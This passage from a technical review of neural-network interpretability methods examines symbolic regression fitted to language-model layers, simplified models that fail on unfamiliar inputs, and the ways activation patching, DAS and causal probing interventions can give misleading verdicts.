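In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on seven tasks, including months, weekdays and musical notes. For each task, they searched separately for a small set of neurons in one layer that was enough to preserve the model's performance. A typical pair of tasks shared only 12% of the neurons in their combined sets, whereas Llama's sets were drawn almost entirely from the same 28 neurons.

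This might mean that Qwen has no shared adder, but the two searches used different criteria. Desai and Pendharkar also tested only shifts of one or two steps, which a model might handle without general addition. Only three of their seven sets met the original performance standard on new prompts. Copying activations from one task to another restored much more of the lost performance when both tasks involved the same shift. The tasks may therefore encode movement along a cycle in partly compatible ways, even when the neurons differ. But a different shift also gives a different answer, so the test doesn't fully separate the operation from its result.

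Even for Llama, the account has a gap between layer 18 and the late circle, because Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how the model turns 14 into February. They also tested only questions that count forwards, not ones such as "What month is four months before July?"

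## Do formulas found by symbolic regression hold outside the data they were fitted to?

A direct way to test a formula for part of a network is to replace that part with the formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark wrote their helix into one activation, on short arithmetic prompts, whereas a formula that replaces a whole component has to work on every token of ordinary text. The test is more informative when that text differs more from the text used for fitting.

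### Replacing layers with formulas

Tan and colleagues replaced some of the MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 layers, with formulas found by symbolic regression, mainly to make the model run faster. Each block takes in 1,536 numbers, far too many for a symbolic search, so they used PCA to compress its input to 32 numbers and its output to eight. They then used PySR to search for eight formulas, one for each output number, using 6,000 samples from Wikipedia articles.

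They measured the damage by perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/N)·Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of the text before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The unedited model's perplexity was 10.62 in the first version of the paper, from February 2026, and 10.79 in a later version. The table shows how much it rose:

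| Change to the layers | Three layers (first version) | Three layers (later version) | Seven layers (later version) | Ten layers (later version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, original MLPs kept | 3.11 | 1.65 | 10.06 | 58.73 |
| Compression, formulas in place of MLPs | 3.14 | 1.65 | 6.38 | 19.72 |
| MLPs skipped | 6.97 | 2.25 | 9.26 | 40.82 |

Replacing three layers with formulas reduces the model's performance almost no more than compression alone does. Tan and colleagues conclude that compression, rather than the formulas, limits the method. This is useful to anyone who wants a faster model, but it's weaker evidence that the formulas describe what the layers do.

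One reason is that some layers matter little. For the later version, Tan and colleagues replaced each layer separately, then started with the layers whose replacement did the least damage. Skipping the first three of these raised perplexity by only 2.25, and using the formulas instead prevented about a quarter of that rise. Some of that improvement may come from PCA, which subtracts the average before compressing and adds it back afterwards. Eight formulas that always returned 0 would therefore still have supplied each layer's average output. A control that used only this average would show how much the formulas add.

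The results for seven and ten layers are stranger, because the formulas did much better than the compressed MLPs they were fitted to imitate. A perfect imitation would have done just as badly, so the formulas must differ from the MLPs in ways that help, perhaps because they are less sensitive to the errors that earlier replacements introduce. The dark matter formula had the same problem, since it predicted the simulation better than its network did.

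In the tests of single layers, the formulas and compression alone gave perplexities within 0.5 of each other for 26 of the 28 layers. But in the second layer, compression raised perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by 1,982. Tan and colleagues don't explain this. The cause may be that the search could use inverses and exponentials. A term such as 1/(x − 3) can be harmless on 6,000 samples and enormous on a later token where x is close to 3.

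All these tests used Wikipedia text for both fitting and evaluation. The first version's appendix gives conflicting accounts of which portion the researchers used for fitting, but the three conditions ranked in the same order on both portions. The formulas' variables are principal components, which have no names, so even a successful replacement wouldn't show that a layer computes with a particular quantity, such as a count or a date.

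### A sine wave in the multiplication table

Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas with named variables, this time to the answers of Llama-3.2-1B. They asked it questions such as "What is 193 + 374 = ?", extracted the number from each reply, and ran PySR on the inputs and answers. These formulas describe the model's replies, along with any mistakes in extracting the numbers. They don't describe activations. For three of the four tasks, the search selected:

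| Task | Correct formula | Selected formula, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | x₀ + x₁ | x₁·[1.07 + 1/(x₀ − 70.16) − ε·(x₁ + 1/(sin x₁ + 0.80))]·x₀ |
| Multiplication | x₀·x₁ | x₁·[x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin x₀)] |
| Celsius to Fahrenheit | 1.8x + 32 | 1/[(x − 168.86)(x − 129.65)] + x/(x − 51.87) + 33.79 |

Here ε is a small constant whose value the paper doesn't give. Two of the formulas look misprinted. The temperature formula converts 30 °C to 32.4 °F instead of 86 °F. The addition formula multiplies the two numbers, but it would come close to their sum if the final x₀ had a plus sign before it.

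The multiplication formula is the best one to examine because it makes sense as printed. For 484 × 726, one of the paper's example prompts, it gives 351,219 instead of 351,384. The extra term is similarly small for most numbers, but it becomes very large when sin x₀ is close to 1.66/31.3, or about 0.053. Among three-digit numbers, this happens at 132, 223, 842 and 933. At 223, sin x₀ is 0.05305, and the printed constants give about −760,000 for 223 × 500, which should be 111,500. The exact figure is unreliable because the constants are rounded, but any constants that round to the printed ones give an answer that is off by at least 45,000.

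Llama may fail on one of these numbers, or the sample may have contained none of them, in which case the spike didn't worsen the fit. A term like this can also reduce the average error by matching one or two wild answers while leaving the rest nearly unchanged. Tan and colleagues note that the correct formula was on PySR's list for every task except counting, and they interpret the extra terms as a sign of systematic errors by the model. They don't report a test on new questions. Asking Llama for a few dozen products with 223 in them would show whether its answers also spike there.

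The sine probably reflects the search settings, which allowed PySR to take the sine only of a single variable or constant. It repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, which isn't one of the periods researchers have found in number representations, such as 2, 5 and 10. A wave with a period of 10 needs sin(0.628x₀), which the settings ruled out, so a real pattern with that period could have appeared only in a distorted form.

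The fourth task was to count the 1s in a string of six binary digits. The selected formula leaves out the last two digits, and for 000000 it gives −4.8. Since a count can't be negative, the formula is probably a poor overall fit to the model's answers rather than a rule the model follows.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar input

None of these experiments measured what happens on a different kind of text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues had already done so for a form of compression much like Tan and colleagues', in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

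The original models were nearly perfect on strings with new patterns of opening and closing, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the queries and keys that direct the second layer's attention. They kept only the directions along which these vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings.

The simplified model, which kept only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns the two often disagreed, although the original was still almost always right. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have concluded that the original couldn't handle new patterns.

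Friedman and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions encode coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which may be enough for easy strings. The model needs finer differences in depth on harder strings, but the compression removes them because they account for less of the variation. The deepest strings also contain depths that never occurred in the 1,000 training strings, so simplifying with a wider range of strings might have closed part of the gap.

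A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. In another version, which involved no fitting to data, Friedman and colleagues gave all of the attention to the bracket with the highest score. This version closely matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

Tan and colleagues found a larger effect of this kind when they trained a network on one path of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions never settle into a repeating cycle. They replaced the central part of the network with formulas from PySR. The network predicted the training path better than the formulas did, but the formulas had a much lower error across 200 paths from random starting points. The formulas are therefore a better model of the Lorenz system, but they don't describe how the network behaves from other starting points.

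Friedman and colleagues also tested models trained to predict the next character in Java code. They compressed one attention head at a time (each layer has several heads, which move information between tokens). The compressed and original models agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Compressing one head, which seems to copy such words, reduced agreement on them to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, possibly because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

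The results for code suggest that a drop in quality can depend heavily on the input text. Qwen's rise of 3.14 on Wikipedia text is therefore weak evidence of how the same formulas would perform on code or conversation.

### Five laws of gravity from one model

In the graph network experiments, symbolic regression recovered force laws from a network whose design already separated the forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a model without such a design. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position.

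The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, partly because planets move little between observations. Based on the paper's error figures, always repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's, and still about 1,000 times smaller when both predicted 100 steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further, or fine-tuned it, to output the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. They applied PySR to the fine-tuned model's outputs, with the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r as variables. They did this five times with different samples of 1,000 points, each of which they called a galaxy:

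| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

To check the procedure, they built an "oracle" that received the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's outputs in all five samples.

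The formulas clearly aren't Newton's law. A likely explanation for their differences is that no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r fits the transformer's outputs well. Many poor formulas then fit about equally well, and the choice among them depends on the sample and on the random steps of the search. Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer extrapolates as if it "constructs different laws for each sample". It can't be applying a different law to each sample, because all five were drawn at random from the outputs of one fine-tuned model on one test set, and that model is a single function.

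The formulas support this reading. The planets in these simulations have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass. If m₁ is the planet's mass, the second formula always gives about 0.540, and if m₂ is the planet's mass, the fifth always gives about 0.858. Either way, the best formula the search found for at least one sample was nearly constant.

The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but such a light planet barely affects its own orbit, so its mass can't be worked out from its positions. The oracle received the mass directly. The transformer had only two known forces from each test system, which Vafa and colleagues added to the fine-tuning data to give it some information about the scale. The forces also span about nine orders of magnitude, and fine-tuning minimised the squared error, so a few heavy planets close to their suns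 would have dominated the error.

Two further experiments reduce this concern. In one, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on our own solar system with each planet's forces rescaled to a maximum of 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. The predicted forces were still poor. In the other, they trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses. PySR returned m₁/exp(r), which is simpler than most of the earlier formulas but still wrong.

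### What a model learns easily

Vafa and colleagues call their main method an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when its data allow many. They retrain the model on many small, made-up tasks and examine how it fills in the missing answers. The method doesn't involve formulas, and unlike the probes in earlier sections, it doesn't read activations.

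One of their examples is a walker on a line with five positions. The input is a list of moves, such as "right, right, left", and the walker starts at position 1. That list and the single move "right" both end at position 2. For each task, the researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled lists. If the model organises its input by position, it should give the same label to any two lists that end at the same position, whatever the task.

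Let m(x) be the fine-tuned model's answer for input x. Across 100 such tasks, the researchers compute two scores:

- respecting state: the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ end in the same position
- distinguishing state: 1 minus the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when they end in different positions.

Both scores are needed because a model that always answers 0 would do perfectly on the first. After rescaling, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer that had learned to always predict legal moves scored 0.48 and 0.68, compared with 0.27 and 0.74 for an untrained one. An LSTM did better, with 0.78 and 0.92.

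The made-up tasks for the planets were simple linear functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The fine-tuned transformer often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar states.

The method can also test alternatives to the proposed state. In Othello, two different boards can allow the same next moves. Transformers trained on Othello games were worse at distinguishing such boards (0.46) than at distinguishing boards that allow different moves (0.63). They seem to have learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which is all their training required.

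However, the scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples per task instead of 500, the Othello transformer's score for distinguishing boards fell from 0.85 to 0.36, while its score for respecting them rose from 0.58 to 0.86. The probe is therefore best for comparing models under the same conditions.

Vafa and colleagues say they study how a model learns, not what its activations encode. This matters for the five formulas because PySR fitted them only to the outputs of a model that fine-tuning had already changed. The original transformer might have no representation of force, it might have one that fine-tuning failed to use, or it might predict orbits accurately by a method that doesn't need forces. Deciding among these possibilities requires looking inside the original network.

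### Kepler at 100 steps, Newton at two

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined internal representations, though mostly in new networks. They describe the earlier result as forces failing to emerge in the transformer's internal representations, which Vafa and colleagues hadn't examined. In the original transformer, Liu and colleagues studied only the embeddings. That model divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and has to learn from scratch which bins are neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that represents positions this poorly can't work out distances reliably, let alone forces. But later layers could combine the embeddings into a better representation of position, and the model's accurate predictions suggest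 that they do something like this.

They then trained small transformers that receive the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the models to recover from their own errors. They mainly varied context length, the number of past positions a model receives. According to Newton, a planet's next position follows from its current position and velocity, so two recent positions are roughly enough to predict the next one. Kepler's approach would fit an ellipse to many past positions and continue along it.

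Liu and colleagues trained separate models with different context lengths and ran linear probes on their activations. For each quantity, they report the best R² found anywhere in the network:

| Context length | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the balance shifted steadily from force to ellipse as the context grew. Models with longer contexts also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that short contexts produce a Newtonian model and long contexts a Keplerian one.

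The pattern is clear, but both kinds of quantity were highly readable in both kinds of model. Because the sun's mass was the same in every simulation, two exact positions determine the whole ellipse, and the force depends only on the current position. All of these quantities are therefore functions of the input, and a wide enough layer with random weights can make such functions linearly readable. The raw input alone wouldn't be enough, since a linear formula in position gives an R² of only 0.28 for each component of the force on circular orbits of the sizes simulated. Probing untrained networks would show how much of the remaining readability comes from training.

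With two positions, any model that predicts well also has to produce something close to the force. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × force,

where the force is per unit of the planet's mass. The force is then a weighted sum of the two inputs and the correct output, so a linear probe could find it wherever the network holds all three. On a circular orbit of radius 1, with the time step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used, the approximation is off by only 0.3%. It's much worse when a planet on a long, thin orbit passes close to the sun, so it may not explain an R² of 0.999 by itself. But it does suggest that restricting the context makes the force hard to avoid, whether or not the model has anything like a general law.

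Liu and colleagues didn't edit any activations. They acknowledge that their probes provide only implicit knowledge and require researchers to know in advance what to look for. A direct test would double the force along the directions the probes found in the model with a context of two, then check the next prediction. For a planet at a distance of 1 from the sun, the predicted position should move 0.04 closer to the sun. In the model with a context of 100, editing the ellipse should move the predicted path onto the new curve. Varying the sun's mass would also help, by separating the force from quantities that depend only on position.

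### Repeating the search on new samples

Running the search again on a fresh sample takes little effort and can prevent a serious mistake. If Vafa and colleagues had drawn only one sample, they might have reported whichever of the five formulas it produced as the model's law of gravity. When the formula changes completely from one sample to the next, none of the versions should be read as the network's rule.

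Comparing the formulas' values is safer than comparing their written forms, because two expressions can look unrelated and give almost the same numbers, as the multiplication formula and x₀·x₁ do for most inputs. If several formulas agree over the range of interest, the relationship may be stable even though PySR returns a different expression each time.

Stability across random samples has the same weakness as a good score on held-out data, because the samples share their correlations. The samples need to differ in a way that could expose the error. For planets, researchers could fit one formula to light planets near their suns and another to heavy planets far away, then test each on the other group.

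Recovering the correct physical law from a network doesn't guarantee that the network follows it closely. When Tan and colleagues repeated the graph network experiment for the 1/r² force, they recovered the right form from both message components of the network that had the largest prediction errors. They recovered it from only one component of an unrestricted network with less than half the error.

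The oracle in Vafa and colleagues' experiment is an even clearer case, because it contains no law of gravity. For each new state, it finds the two most similar states in its training data and predicts from their forces. PySR returned m₁m₂/r² in every sample because the stored forces obey that law and the test states were close to the stored ones. If a planet moved to twice the distance of the farthest stored example, the formula would give a quarter of that example's force, but the oracle would still return roughly the stored force.

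## When can an intervention give the wrong verdict?

A test that edits activations can seem to confirm a formula for something the network never uses, or to refute one for something it does use.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Suppose a layer has two activations, u and v, and the network outputs v. On natural inputs, u is 1 or −1, depending on some property of the input, and v is always 0. The output is therefore always 0, and u has no effect on it.

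A researcher happens to study the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2. The activation's value along d is 0.71 for inputs with the property and −0.71 for the others, so a formula in terms of the property fits perfectly. The researcher then copies the value along d from an input with u = 1 into one with u = −1:

(−1, 0) + [0.71 − (−0.71)]·d = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

Suppose the direction u varies across inputs but doesn't affect the output, while the direction v affects the output but never varies. Patching along the diagonal between them turns a difference in u into a change in v, which changes the output from 0 to 1. The formula then passes both the fit and the intervention, even though the network doesn't use the property the formula tracks.

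Copying the whole activation from the natural donor exposes the mistake. The activation becomes (1, 0), and the output stays at 0.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and give an example from GPT-2 Small. The task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a single direction that carries the order of the two names. They searched the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the residual stream after that layer.

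The effect of each patch was measured by how much of the gap it closed between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A value above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average, which was the aim.

| What they patched | Gap closed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
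| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

In the MLP, one direction had a much larger effect than the whole activation that contains it, as in the example with u and v. This can happen because the MLP turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. In the residual stream, the direction and the whole activation gave similar results. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there for this reason and because everything that earlier layers have computed at that token has to pass through it.

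Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on names, places and sentence templates that they hadn't used in the search, but this didn't expose the problem. Comparing the directions with random ones wouldn't have exposed it either, because a random direction among thousands does very little, so any direction found by a search looks special. A fairer comparison repeats the search in a network with random weights. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

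Changing a fact in a model can give the wrong verdict about where the model stored it. A small edit to an MLP's weights may make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome even if that layer never stored the tower's location.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) first objects to the test in the table's third row, which keeps only the part of a direction that affects the output. Wu and colleagues apply the test to a toy network from Makelov et al.'s paper. The network turns an input x into the activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat h₃ as genuinely carrying x, and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the illusory direction.

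The part of the h₃ direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the intended change. Wu and colleagues conclude that the test rejects even the right direction.

That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction as it is, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Rescaling removes the loss, because the patched activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. But the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, since the part of it that affects the output points the same way. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right to doubt the test, though for a different reason. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is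 artificial here, because rotating the three activations would exchange the directions' roles.

The intervention had a substantial effect for one direction in one layer, even though it changed only 4.2% of answers. Wu and colleagues point out that the gap measure can reach 50% when a probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025, but the gap in GPT-2 was large. The model typically favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and closing 46.7% of that gap would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1.

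They also criticise the experiments on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert the second fact's answer. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiments on names.

The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard these directions as real facts about how networks represent information. For instance, the MLP might contain two parts that both carry the order of the names and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely, especially since random weights give the same result. On either view, the whole MLP passes on almost no information about the order of the names, so a successful patch along one direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. The two groups' measurements also agree. Wu and colleagues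 changed 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the MLP.

### Activations that never occur naturally

The network never produces the first example's activation, (0, 1), by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, from November 2025, shows that edits often produce such activations. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the disc. The researchers prove that swapping coordinates between enough pairs of activations will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

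They also examined three methods used on language models. One adds the difference between two average activations, another is a version of DAS, and the third replaces activations with approximations built from a learned set of features. All three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. The edits to Llama's number waves, at ten times their natural size, probably did too.

Whether a departure from the activations that natural inputs produce matters depends on the claim. The paper calls a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. For example, if later layers depend only on the sign of an activation, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect on the output, even if 5 never occurs in that context. The paper calls a departure "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, or if it changes behaviour in contexts that the researcher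 hasn't tested.

An example in the paper has four activations. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Three units read them:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network answers A if the units add up to more than 0. To change its answer from B to A, a researcher adds the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

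| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Average of the two As | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

Both edits produce the intended answer, but the first works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the network distinguishes A from B along this direction.

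The researchers support their diagnosis by moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, after which the network no longer answers A. However, that mixture is the average in the last row. An average of natural activations isn't necessarily natural, and the network classifies this one as B even though it contains only A activations. Any edit moved there would therefore fail the check.

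The same concern applies to part of their remedy. When they train DAS, they add a penalty that keeps each edited activation h close to a target t, the average of natural activations for which the variables have the intended values:

penalty = ½‖h − t‖² − ½cos(h, t).

In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On an artificial task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. The directions learned this way also worked better on classes left out of training. The researchers note that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that every hidden pathway stays inactive, and that they have no general method for identifying harmful departures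 from the natural activations.

A simpler control is to copy the whole activation from a natural donor, a real input for which the variable has the intended value and which otherwise matches the base input. If this and the partial edit lead to different answers, the partial edit may have opened a hidden pathway. The researcher can also check whether the partial edit activates any unit that is inactive on natural inputs.

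### Removing too little or too much

A deletion may leave some of the property behind, in which case unchanged performance doesn't show that the network doesn't need the property. The deletion may also damage other information.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both problems in BERT. The model had to choose between verb forms such as "lock" and "locks" after phrases such as "the boy with the keys". The correct form depends on whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, not on the noun just before the verb, "keys". An edit to the subject's number should therefore leave information about that noun intact.

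They trained separate validation probes for the two properties on data in which the properties were independent. Completeness measures how close the first probe's prediction comes to the intended one. After an edit from singular to plural, the probe should give plural a probability of 100%, and after a deletion it should give each value 50%. Selectivity measures how little the second probe's prediction changes. Reliability combines the two scores, C and S, as 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low. These are the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

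| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: push the activation across a linear probe's boundary | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient methods: adjust the activation to change a nonlinear probe's answer | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP: delete one probe direction after another | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE: delete a learned set of directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

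Elazar and colleagues used INLP to test whether BERT needs parts of speech. Its completeness of 0.33 means that, after the deletion, the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. This doesn't prove that the original value survived, because the score doesn't depend on which value got the higher probability. The probe's training data also included no activations without a subject number, since no English sentence produces one. Canby and colleagues think this mismatch probably explains the low scores for both deletion methods. The scores are therefore a reason to distrust deletion as a test, but weaker evidence that BERT could still read the property.

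The best method also depends on the layer. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in the last three, but no method was reliable in every layer.

Testing an edit at several strengths helps to interpret a drop in performance. Stronger edits generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. The gradient methods damaged BERT's choice of verbs most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they also destroyed much more information about the other noun. A researcher who tried only the strongest edit might attribute all the damage to the subject's number.

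Comparing the effect of deleting a property's direction with that of deleting random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did, catches general damage but can miss damage to a related property. Suppose the directions for two properties have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the activations vary equally in every direction. Deleting the first direction then removes 0.6², or 36%, of the variance along the second. Deleting a random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions removes only 1/768 of that variance, or 0.13%, on average. The first property would therefore look important even if the network used only the second. A better control is to delete the second direction while leaving the first as intact as possible.

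*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to newer models. AlterRep's selectivity on the same kind of sentence was 0.65 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.32 for the much smaller Pythia-70M, so a method validated on one model may not be selective on another.

The paper's own method was more reliable on both models, with scores of 0.87 and 0.89. It needs no probe, because it moves the final activation directly to raise the score of the target word, such as "are", and lower the score of the original word, such as "is". But an edit like this would change the answer even if the model had never computed whether the subject was singular or plural, and it could also make the model say an unrelated word such as "banana". A high reliability score therefore doesn't show that an edit is a good test of whether the model uses the subject's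 number.

### When another component takes over

A network may perform normally after a deletion because another component has replaced the missing one. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others, who found that large language models have backup components that become active when a researcher removes the usual one.

To see how this affects a test, suppose the input has a property z, activation a equals z, and a backup computes b = max(0, z − a). The output is a + b. On natural inputs, b is 0 and a supplies the whole output. For an input with z = 3:

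| Value written into a | Backup b | Output | Output with b held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deleted) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 (natural) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Deleting a has no effect on the output, so a researcher might reject the correct formula a = z because a seems idle. Graded doses reveal its effect, because the output follows a when a rises above 3. If a backup also cancelled increases, however, graded doses wouldn't help. Holding later components at their natural values, as in the last column, works in both cases, but it requires knowing which components to hold and may create combinations that never occur naturally.

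Backup heads may have influenced one of the results on GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues found one direction with DAS and computed another from the three attention heads known to copy the correct name. Patching the second direction changed 45.1% of answers, compared with 74.8% for the DAS direction. They conjecture that the DAS direction also influences other heads, including known backups for those three.

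### Alignments that fit any algorithm

DAS considers only rotations of a network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the search can use any reversible map, a perfect match exists between essentially any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it. The main condition is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. A sufficiently flexible map can then distinguish every input and act as a lookup table for the answers the algorithm requires.

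Such maps reached an IIA of 100% on the task of choosing between two names, even in language models with random weights that couldn't do the task. The match disappeared on names that weren't in a map's training data, so held-out counterfactuals detect this problem even though they missed the dormant pathway.

Restricting the map also helps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a flexible map had nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy, but was sometimes higher, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. An untrained copy of the network is again a useful baseline.
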